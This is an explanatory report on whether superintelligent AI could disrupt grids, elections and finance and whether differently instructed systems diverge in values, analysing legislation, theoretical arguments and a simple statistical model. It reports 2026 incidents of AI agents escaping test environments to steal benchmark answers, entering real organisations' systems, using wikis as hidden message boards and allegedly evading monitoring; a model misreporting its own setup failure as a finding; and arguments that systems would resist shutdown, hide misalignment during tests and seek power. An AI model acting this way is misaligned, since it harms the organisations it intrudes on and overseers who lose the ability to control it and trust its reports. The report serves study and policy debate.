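# Could artificial superintelligence disrupt infrastructure, elections and finance, and would differently instructed systems diverge in values?

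## What superintelligence means and how AI systems receive their values

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some scientists, legislators and campaigners warn that such a system could disable power grids and other essential services, distort elections and bring down financial systems, with each failure making the others worse. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that Alex Sobel, a UK Labour MP, told the House of Commons in September 2026 that superintelligent AI could seize critical infrastructure and run influence operations. Another argument is that if governments leave AI unregulated, companies and states will give their systems different ethical instructions, and the systems' values will diverge.

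Some other writers expect AI to spread like earlier technologies, slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Others think the main danger is growing dependence on ordinary software. No superintelligence exists, so all sides base their arguments on weaker systems, past failures and models.

### Definitions of superintelligence

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean an intellect well above humanity's in all practical domains, including scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a call for prohibition with more than 71,000 signatures, similarly describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

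Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set a higher bar in *From AGI to ASI* by comparing ASI with whole organisations of people. Their ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it finishes perhaps ten times faster. They place artificial general intelligence (AGI) well below this, at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A system that excels in only one domain, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, counts as neither. One ASI might consist of millions of copies working at once, because software can be copied perfectly, including its memories. It would still face the limits of physics and computation, so the term does not imply unlimited ability.

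*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US proposal by Sanders and Casar from September 2026, sets a much lower threshold. It would cover any AI system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is close to what the DeepMind researchers call AGI.

British campaigners have preferred a definition based on security. Sobel's "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems inside them, in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment by June 2026. ControlAI, the campaign group that worked on it, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the text defines superintelligence as AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international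 stability".

The UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* mentions superintelligence outside its list of defined terms, in a duty to report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies. One of those causes is the development of systems with the three powers, "including" systems that people describe as superintelligent, which makes superintelligence one example within a wider class. The shutdown power does not require superintelligence either, and an ordinary model used by a capable criminal could meet its test. The minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system in a data centre caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

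ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which Sobel introduced separately in September, does define an ASI system as one that can seriously damage UK security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

Defining superintelligence by the harm a system could do is practical for regulators, who would not need to measure general intelligence. But whether a system qualifies would then depend on the state's defences as much as on the system itself, so the same model might qualify against a weak government but not a strong one. The definition also largely predetermines whether superintelligence could disable a grid or overwhelm a state, because a system incapable of harm would not count as superintelligent. The rest of this report uses the capability definition, which leaves that question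 open.

### Why the threshold is hard to draw

Behind the DeepMind definitions stands a formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score. It averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could generate, and gives simpler tasks more weight:

score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task, V is the reward that the agent can expect on that task, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces the task. No general method finds the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the score exactly, and its usefulness is conceptual. The scale is continuous and has no point at which superintelligence begins, so any threshold is a convention.

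Real systems also improve unevenly. A model may outperform every specialist at one task but fail at another that an office junior finds easy, so whether it counts as superintelligent depends on which tasks are chosen. The human standard changes too, because people achieve more with better software and textbooks. In the extreme case, they could build an ASI and have it do the task for them. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit the human experts in their comparison to 2010 technology.

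In January, the minister Baroness Lloyd told the UK House of Lords that both the definition of superintelligence and its feasibility remain under debate (Hansard, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, calls ASI "a moving target" and sets thresholds on the computation used to train a system. Computation is easier to measure than intelligence, but according to the DeepMind group's figures, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds every year. A fixed ceiling would therefore allow stronger systems each year unless regulators kept lowering it or also restricted research.

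ControlAI's bill also lists four "precursor skills" as warning signs: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, each without meaningful human direction. The manipulation clause exempts opinions and expression that the European Convention on Human Rights protects, so it probably wouldn't cover a system that only persuaded voters to adopt a political view.

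### What the strongest systems could do in late 2026

The most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time are called frontier models. By late 2026 they had done work that few human specialists could match. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" under an outside force, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, with draft fixes. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

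Many of these models now work as AI agents, which take actions to complete a task. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model filling in online forms and updating customer records. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

Even the leading models remain stronger in some areas than in others. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167, as Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The gap between benchmark results and performance on ordinary work is wider. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own working week, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and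 graded the results as they would grade an employee's. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, and the work on every task would have needed revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test.

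Newer models still have this problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard in November, not even the two that led Epoch's capabilities index. The tasks are a small sample from one research group, and Epoch had already dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it.

People in the field disagree about whether even AGI has arrived. The newsletter Latent Space reported in September that a leading figure at OpenAI thought it had, while the business professor Ethan Mollick's answer in November was "almost", or "jagged AGI". A lawyer could already argue that a current model qualifies as superintelligent under the wording of the Sanders and Casar proposal. No current model meets the DeepMind definition, which requires outperforming tens of thousands of experts at nearly everything,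 because none can reliably do even one research group's weekly work. Current models lack breadth and dependable judgement more than peak ability, and it is uncertain how long that will remain true. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, larger budgets and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, but they decline to predict what abilities this growth will produce.

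### How values and instructions enter a system

Two parties shape most AI products. The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it to use and may add its own instructions. A company that runs a chatbot on a model it trained plays both roles.

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. Some of the stages below change the weights, while others change only the text the model reads before it answers.

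| Stage | Who controls it | What it alters | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer; indirectly, everyone who wrote the text | Weights | Usually the life of the model, and of models built from it |
| Training against a model specification | Developer | Weights | Until further training changes it |
| Fine-tuning | Developer, or a deployer with access | Weights | Until further training changes it |
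| System prompt | Usually the deployer | Text the model reads | Until the deployer edits it |
| User's request | User | Text the model reads | Usually one conversation |

In an invented example of these stages, a developer called Alder builds a general-purpose model, and an energy supplier called Brightwell uses it to answer customers.

Alder first trains the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, websites and code, including consumer law, angry letters about bills and advice on how to stall a complainant. The model learns to write like a fair-minded clerk and like an evasive one, and it picks up whatever moral assumptions run through the text. Alder can filter the collection, but nobody writes these assumptions down as rules.

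The next step is to write a model specification, which states how the model should behave and what it should value. Alder's requires honesty towards customers even when it costs the deployer money. The specification affects the model indirectly. People, or other AI models, score sample answers against it, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The result depends on what the scores reward, which may differ from what the developer meant. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, an agent that learned from its points total went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

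Brightwell then pays for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples. It supplies 20,000 past conversations that ended quickly, many of them because a clerk had talked the customer out of a refund. The model learns to do the same, though no manager ordered it. Fine-tuning can also weaken the effects of earlier training. If Alder had published the weights for anyone to download, Brightwell could have done all this without Alder's knowledge.

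The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before any customer speaks. Brightwell's prompt tells the model to offer account credit before a refund and to pass any claim above £200 to a member of staff. Suppose Brightwell overcharges a customer by £120, and she asks for her money back and whether she must accept credit. The model offers credit because the prompt tells it to. It also tells her that she may insist on the money, because Alder's training favoured honest answers, but it does so in the faintly discouraging tone it learned from the old conversations. If she tells it to ignore Brightwell's rules, it will probably refuse, because leading developers train their models to rank the developer's rules above the deployer's and the deployer's above the user's.

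If Brightwell deletes the prompt, the credit-first rule is gone from the next conversation, but the discouraging tone stays in every copy of the model until someone retrains it. ControlAI's bill concentrates on the training stages, whose effects last longer. It would have developers filter training data and make sure that training, fine-tuning and reinforcement do not reward the dangerous skills it lists.

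Products also add safeguards that are separate from the model's weights and instructions. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, without the automatic reviews and confirmation rules it normally runs with. Astra caused fewer unwanted outcomes than the other models tested, and did even better when OpenAI restored those protections. A product's behaviour is therefore an imperfect guide to how the underlying model behaves.

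### Instructions, dispositions and goals

The Brightwell model offers credit because it was instructed to. Its honesty and its reluctance over refunds are trained dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation. Its obedience to the system prompt is also a trained disposition, and clever or unusual requests can sometimes break it. Researchers can tell an instruction from a disposition by removing the instruction and checking whether the behaviour continues.

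The claim that a model has a goal is stronger than the claim that it has a disposition, and harder to establish. A model with the goal of keeping refunds low would change its methods whenever it met an obstacle. If it were told to approve every valid claim, it might file complaints under the wrong heading or schedule return calls for the day after a deadline. If it were moved to the billing department to write software, it might design a refund form that few customers could complete. A tendency to discourage refunds in chat gives little reason to expect any of this, so evidence of a disposition does not amount to evidence of a goal. A model's answers to an ethics questionnaire are not evidence of a goal either. They show how it responds to questionnaires, and if a system prompt was in place, they may show only that it follows instructions.

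Value divergence here means a lasting difference in what AI systems favour when they face the same choice. Two copies of Alder's model with opposite system prompts will treat customers differently, but if their deployers swap prompts, the copies will swap behaviour too, because their weights are identical. The systems themselves diverge only if the different instructions shape their training. Even without such training, a government could make its copy behave differently from others for twenty years by keeping its own prompt in place.

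## The case that a superintelligent system would endanger all three

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks, expects AI to cause a major disaster by the end of 2027. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told the *Guardian* in November 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). He meant an attack on the power system that causes a massive brownout (a partial loss of electricity supply), not a nuclear accident. AI systems might carry out the attack on their own or under the direction of hostile people.

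Reports of the interview disagree about whether the brownout causes the financial failure. In Landymore's account, the brownout brings down the world financial system. EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026) instead describes a separate event that takes the financial system offline for a week.

Hinton gave no probability in the reported remarks, and he added that the world could recover. His forecast does not depend on superintelligence, since it covers only the next year or so. He described a graver danger from later systems in an interview with Kennedy (2026), *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*. He saw a "significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity, and said that a superintelligent system could easily do so if it saw people as an obstacle.

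Alex Sobel, the MP behind the British shutdown amendment, writes in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that a superintelligent system made with anything like today's methods would resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. He calls it a "threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other, so he wants a ban as well as a kill switch.

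The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied alignment for two decades, makes a fuller argument in *The Problem* (2024), where its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act soon. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat loss of control as a national security threat alongside terrorism and rivalry between states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They doubt that countries would keep to a voluntary halt and expect them to deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, whereas MIRI wants a worldwide halt.

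### The argument in five links

The reasons these writers give fit together as a chain:

1. A company or a state builds a superintelligent system.
2. The system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, or it serves a hostile user.
3. It gains access to the computers behind essential services, to the channels that inform voters, or to banks and markets.
4. It can do serious damage with that access.
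5. People cannot stop it, or cannot repair the damage in time.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, similarly divides the case for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The conclusion depends on every premise, so it can be no more probable than the least probable one. Access, damage and recovery also have to be assessed separately for each domain, because a system that could crash a market might still be unable to keep a grid down.

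### Why someone might build it, and why its goals might be wrong

MIRI expects superintelligence because leading companies are trying to build AI as capable as people, and human ability is not a natural stopping point. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying human games, surpassed every human player after three days. Developers can also add computing power far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain.

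Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI could take over AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. Competition might then push governments to continue despite the danger. The physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control.

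The claim about unintended goals has two parts. The first is that a superintelligent system would have goals at all, meaning that it would steer persistently towards an outcome. MIRI illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish, which has no feelings about winning but changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it. Long real-world projects constantly run into obstacles, so a system that can finish them must adapt in a similar way. Companies train for this persistence because customers will pay for it.

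The second part of the argument is that developers cannot reliably choose a system's goals. Training rewards behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left them with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to good food but now leads them to junk food. Tests may not reveal the problem, because a system has good reason to behave well until it has a real chance of seizing power.

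The comparison with evolution is suggestive but limited, because developers choose the training examples and can correct a model between versions, which evolution could not do. MIRI grants that machine learning is much less random than natural selection, but argues that correction stops working once a system is strong enough to resist it. If MIRI is right, developers must prevent the most serious kind of failure without first observing it.

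This dispute does not matter if the user is hostile, because even a perfectly obedient system would be dangerous in the hands of someone who wanted to cause a blackout.

### Why power helps with almost any goal

Suppose a company builds a system whose only aim is to find large prime numbers. Electricity would let it run more computers, and money would buy them. Political influence could keep a government from switching it off or retraining it for other work. A system that aimed to cure a disease or win chess games would benefit from the same things. Theorists call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for the MIRI researchers' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares it to driving, where people have different destinations but nearly all of the drivers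 need fuel.

MIRI infers from this that a system could come into conflict with people without hating them. The system needs no survival instinct to resist shutdown, because it cannot complete its task while it is off. It has a similar reason to resist changes to its goals, since a system with new goals would stop pursuing the old ones. People are also potential competitors, because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals.

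The argument explains why one system might threaten power, politics and finance together, but it points more directly to the system controlling them than to their collapse. A system that runs on the public grid would harm itself by blacking it out. MIRI expects a superintelligent adversary to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. On that account, power and payments could keep working while people gradually lost control of both. A breakdown would come later, when the system attacked its opponents or no longer needed those services.

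A system also won't necessarily pursue power just because power would be useful to it. Most people could use a billion pounds, yet few try to rob a central bank, because the attempt would probably fail and many think it is wrong. A system with a small task, such as booking a journey by Friday, could usually finish it without taking over anything. The incentive to seek power is strongest for a system with open-ended goals, a high chance of success and no trained aversion to the methods required. MIRI would answer that superintelligence raises the chance of success and that developers cannot make such an aversion dependable. The argument that a superintelligent system would seek power therefore depends heavily on the earlier claim about training.

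### Access, damage and recovery

People may give a superintelligent system the access it needs to cause harm. MIRI points out that such a system would be harmless but useless if it were buried underground without a network connection, and companies build AI because they want it to affect the world. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to push companies to give AI more control, because firms that keep people in charge of every decision will fall behind those that automate.

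A system could also break into the computers that run essential services. Their software often has known flaws for years, because operators cannot interrupt the service to fix them or because the software's maker has gone out of business. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this favours attackers, who need only one flaw that the defenders missed. They note that North Korea has stolen billions through computer intrusions, and they suggest that a sufficiently advanced AI that escaped human control might do the same to finance more ambitious projects. For politics they mention blackmail and the manipulation of opponents, which fall short of deciding a national election.

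To convey how much damage a superintelligent system could do, MIRI asks readers to picture it as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than ordinary people, fitting almost two centuries of thought into a week. MIRI accepts that experiments and construction would not speed up by the same factor, but expects such a system to find ways around many delays. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a less exotic route, in which AI could give many more people the ability to mount a sophisticated attack on a grid or water system, something only states and highly skilled teams can do now.

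The last step in the argument is that the harm would be hard to stop and repair. Copies of a system could keep running in other data centres after an operator shut one down, and a fast system could act before people understood what was happening. Some damaged grid equipment takes years to replace. Victims might not know whom to hold responsible, which would slow the response and, between rival states, could start a conflict. Shutting the system down might also become too disruptive to be practical. Hendrycks and colleagues compare future AI to the power grid, which nobody can switch off without enormous disruption.

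Hinton's two warnings differ most on this final point, whether people could recover. He expects people to recover from the disaster he forecasts for 2026 or 2027, but they could not recover from the extinction he fears from superintelligence. A blackout next year would support his forecast but leave the claim about permanent loss of control largely untested.

### A system acting alone, a person misusing it, and an accident

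Public warnings often combine three causes of harm. A system may act on its own, pursuing a goal that nobody gave it or using methods that nobody approved. A person may direct a system to attack. An accident can also cause harm that neither the system nor its user aimed at, as when an automated grid controller misreads a sensor and disconnects a city.

Hinton's forecast covers the first two. Sobel concentrates on systems acting alone. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss terrorism separately from loss of control, which they divide into gradual dependence, deliberate release and accident. In their example of an accident, automated AI research moves faster than its safeguards. In their example of deliberate release, one person releases an agent instructed to "survive and spread", so the misuse leads to actions that the person can no longer direct.

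These causes require different amounts of ability. Misuse and accidents can happen with ordinary models, or with no AI at all, so they do not need the first link in the chain. A system would need much more skill to escape control and stay out of reach. The defences also differ in which causes they address. Checks on customers could stop some misuse but would do nothing about a model that misbehaves inside its developer's laboratory. Manual controls at a power station would help whatever caused the fault.

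### AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 provided firmer evidence for these warnings than thought experiments could. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and testing materials. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models did this to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability, which they took from a Hugging Face database. OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards for the test. It called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow testing goal.

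Hugging Face had identified and contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted the company. Its staff first tried to investigate with a leading American model, but the model's restrictions on hacking hindered them, so they switched to an open Chinese one.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs. It found three cases, the earliest from April, in which its models had entered real organisations' systems, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Two of the organisations told Anthropic that they had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems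 during testing* (2026).

OpenAI's agents also used public websites in ways nobody had intended. *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company admitted in September that agents had turned wiki sites, including a German one, into message boards. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the matter for weeks.

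The government cases were less serious than the phrase "hacked the government" suggests. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) describes agents that read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and used Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no access to accounts or private information at the commission and no changes to its systems. Transluce, an outside research group, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also attempted a rudimentary hack on an Education Department website. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases. Transluce reported other unwanted activity on federal and state sites but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026) covers Anthropic's October statement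 that its own agents had tried to do so during testing.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies slowed some of their work. OpenAI committed to pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, along with some hacking tests, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Most of the training had resumed by September. Two independent testing organisations published analyses of the OpenAI incident, and Anthropic agreed to an outside review of its own incident.

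Some American politicians thought OpenAI had disclosed too little. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) alleged in a letter that the company's agents had carried out a wider campaign to evade safeguards and monitoring than it had admitted. Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not said how often its internal models had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year, or whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests. Much of the public account comes from the companies, so the known cases may not be representative.

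### What the incidents show about goals and access

The Hugging Face case supports part of the claim about unintended goals. OpenAI had given the models the goal of succeeding in the test but had not approved the means they used. Their behaviour resembles MIRI's account of persistent systems, which look for ways around obstacles, but it does not show that they had a lasting goal of their own. They took test answers, and the published account contains no evidence that they would have pursued money or political influence on a different task.

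The evidence on access is stronger. AI agents entered the networks of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack, and some of those organisations did not notice. But entering an ordinary company network does not show that an agent could enter a power station's control system, a bank's payment system or an electoral register. In the government cases with published details, the agents read public pages or failed to get in. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the Hugging Face incident, which the victim itself contained, was still the most severe OpenAI had seen.

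Bad test design explains some of what happened. Anthropic's models had instructions to break into something, and human error put real targets within their reach. In two other incidents, OpenAI's models reached the public internet during outside tests, and OpenAI said the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. Companies remove safeguards in such tests to measure the most a model can do. Customers using the released product would normally face more restrictions.

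That explanation fits the Hugging Face case less well, because OpenAI had tried to keep those models off the internet and they got out anyway. In a test, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took actions the testers had not authorised. People also configure computers badly outside laboratories. A utility could connect an agent to the wrong network, and a hostile user would remove the safeguards deliberately.

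Anthropic says it used the pauses to strengthen its test environments and add real-time monitoring. If agents keep entering outside systems after those changes, it will be much harder to blame the test design.

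## The case that differently instructed systems would diverge in values

AI systems could diverge in values even if each one does exactly what its operator asks, whereas warnings about power-seeking mostly concern a system that pursues goals nobody gave it. People disagree about ethics, so the companies and governments that use AI will give it different instructions, and no authority makes them agree. More capable systems will carry out their instructions more thoroughly, so differences that hardly matter today will become very large.

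No single text seems to make this whole argument. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers each defend parts of it, usually while discussing something else.

### Who defends each step

Suppose two countries, Norland and Sudland, each put an AI system in charge of health spending. Norland instructs its system to maximise the total years of healthy life, and Sudland instructs its system to help the sickest people first. One programme would give 1,000 people an extra healthy year each. Another, at the same cost, would give ten gravely ill children twenty years each. Both systems work as instructed, but Norland's chooses the first programme because it yields 1,000 years rather than 200, while Sudland's chooses the second because it helps the sickest people.

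Sincere and well-informed people hold different moral views, and evidence and reason alone are unlikely to bring them to agreement. The philosopher John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. Voting does not always settle these disagreements either, as Korinek and Balwit (2022) explain in *Aligned with Whom?* with a result from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. In a vote among three equal groups, one might rank hospitals above schools above parks, another schools above parks above hospitals, and the third parks above hospitals above schools. Majorities then prefer hospitals to schools, schools to parks, and parks to hospitals, so the vote produces no overall ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow later showed that the problem is general, and that only a rule letting one person decide everything avoids it. Developers therefore cannot simply look up a complete ranking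 of society's values and train every model on it.

Korinek and Balwit also explain why operators' instructions would differ from one another and from what the public wants. They call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. It works, but it also makes politics more polarised, and Mark leaves it running. The system is directly aligned but socially misaligned. Better technical methods would help the system do what Mark wants, but they would not make it more like a system whose owner cared about polarisation.

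*Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) lists several questions that developers have yet to settle, including what a system should do when its orders conflict with domestic law, and when orders from its host country conflict with American interests. An American company and a Chinese one would probably answer the question about American interests differently.

Developers and operators have to agree on some things, though on far fewer than the full contents of a model specification. Existing law already limits what operators may do with AI. Korinek and Balwit give the example that a civilian must not program a robot to kill someone. Pressure from staff and customers narrows operators' choices further. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) also describes a "morally binding" commitment that the heads of the largest AI companies signed at the White House on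 29 September 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties.

The argument that a system's instructions could have large effects goes back at least to Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom argued that designers would have to choose a superintelligence's original motivations, and that this choice was crucial because the system might become unstoppably powerful. Norland's system today might move a small part of a budget, but a much more capable one could redesign hospitals, medical training and drug research around total years of healthy life. It might also better understand what the health ministry meant, including limits that nobody wrote down, which would prevent some crude misreadings. But Norland and Sudland would still mean different things by their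 instructions.

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith explains the last step, how small differences in values could become large ones, without fully endorsing it. Moral theories agree about familiar cases partly because people built them to fit the same intuitions. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, would support many of the same charities. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to two railway lines around San Francisco that share several stations and then end in different cities.

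### Four things that "divergence" can mean

People use "divergence" for several claims that need different evidence. The health systems can illustrate each of them.

| Meaning | What it would look like | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Different behaviour on request | Norland's system favours total years and Sudland's favours the sickest | Swap the instructions; the choices should swap too |
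| Different trained dispositions | Each system still favours its own country's rule when it has no instructions | Remove the instructions and repeat the same choices |
| Drift over time | Norland's system gradually starts to favour the sickest, although its instructions stay the same | Repeat the same choices over several years and versions |
| Departure from human values | Both systems improve the health statistics by refusing to register sick patients | Compare the choices with what people want |

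The fact that systems have different instructions is direct evidence only that they would behave differently on request. It is evidence of different dispositions only if the instructions shape training. Researchers can measure both kinds of difference in existing models.

Drift needs some further cause, such as developers retraining their models, or competition, which may favour some traits over others. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that such evolutionary pressures could push AI in undesirable directions, and that only global coordination would prevent this. A system might also change its own values by reflecting on them. Carlsmith discusses a view from MIRI's researchers that early AI minds will have many conflicting tendencies, and that small details will decide how each mind resolves them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argues that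 people can correct false beliefs when predictions based on them fail, but that goals have no similar test. Carlsmith replies that people have conflicting tendencies too, so the argument should also make us worry about human reflection. None of this shows that drift would make systems' values diverge. Drift could make systems more alike if companies copied one another's methods or trained on one another's outputs.

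The claim about departure from human values follows from MIRI's view that developers cannot reliably choose a system's goals, and it does not depend on who writes the instructions. If MIRI is right, Norland's and Sudland's systems could agree on every question and still both depart from human values. Agreement between systems is therefore weak evidence that they are safe, and disagreement is also weak evidence of danger, since the people of Norland and Sudland might each be content with their own system.

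### Two objectives with a correlation of 0.9

A simple model can show whether stronger systems must turn small differences into large ones. Suppose every possible health plan has a score under Norland's objective and another under Sudland's. Each set of scores follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their average.) The correlation between the two scores is 0.9, so plans that do well on one usually do well on the other. This relationship can be written as

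Y = 0.9X + 0.44Z

where X is a plan's score under Norland's objective and Y is its score under Sudland's. Z covers everything that matters to Sudland but not to Norland. It has an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no connection to X.

Norland's system examines n plans and picks the one with the highest X. It ignores Z, so the Z of the chosen plan is 0 on average. The chosen plan's expected score under Sudland's objective is therefore 0.9 times the expected highest X. If the system had chosen by Y instead, it would have obtained the expected highest Y, which equals the expected highest X because the two bell curves are identical. Sudland's expected loss is the difference:

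shortfall = (1 − 0.9) × expected maximum of n scores

A more capable system can be thought of as one that searches more plans.

| Plans searched | Sudland's score if the system chooses by Sudland's objective | Sudland's score if the system chooses by Norland's objective | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.49 |

Sudland's shortfall roughly triples as the search grows from ten plans to a million, but Sudland always gets 90% of the improvement it could have had. Under a powerful system that follows Norland's objective, Sudland scores 4.38, which beats all but about six plans in a million. Under a weak system that follows Sudland's own objective, it scores only 1.54.

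*Why the tails come apart* (2015) gives an intuitive reason for the gap. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest people are rarely the best players, because far more people are slightly less tall and a few of them are exceptionally quick or skilful. Very tall people still tend to be better players than fairly tall people. In the same way, the plan that Norland's system picks will rarely be Sudland's favourite, but Sudland will usually rate it highly.

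The shortfall depends on the starting correlation. For a million plans, it would be 2.43 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.5 and 4.86 at zero, where Sudland would do no better than with a plan picked at random. The harm also depends on the units, because half a standard deviation could mean a slightly longer wait for an appointment or thousands of deaths. Still, if scores behave like this, more capable systems do not turn mild disagreement into disaster, so the divergence argument needs some other assumption.

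### When a small difference becomes a disaster

One such assumption is that both objectives compete for a limited resource. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Making everything a red cube would satisfy both, but painting and cutting take energy. If each person wants all the energy that remains, a system that serves the first leaves none for the second.

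The two objectives are then negatively correlated across the remaining choices, however well they agreed before. If the correlation fell to −0.9 in the model above, a search through a million plans would give Sudland an expected score of −4.38, close to that of the worst plan available, and a stronger search would lower the score further.

How often this happens depends on whether people's wants have a limit. Bostrom and his co-authors think great wealth could ease many conflicts, because most people value extra resources less once they have plenty. They calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its size, 5% of output could pay everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. A very rich state that cared only slightly about foreigners could then give all of them a good life. Whether it gave 0.1% or 10% of its income might matter little, as long as it gave something. This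 argument is much weaker for objectives with no natural limit, because someone who wants as many happy minds as possible has as much reason to claim the last available star as the first.

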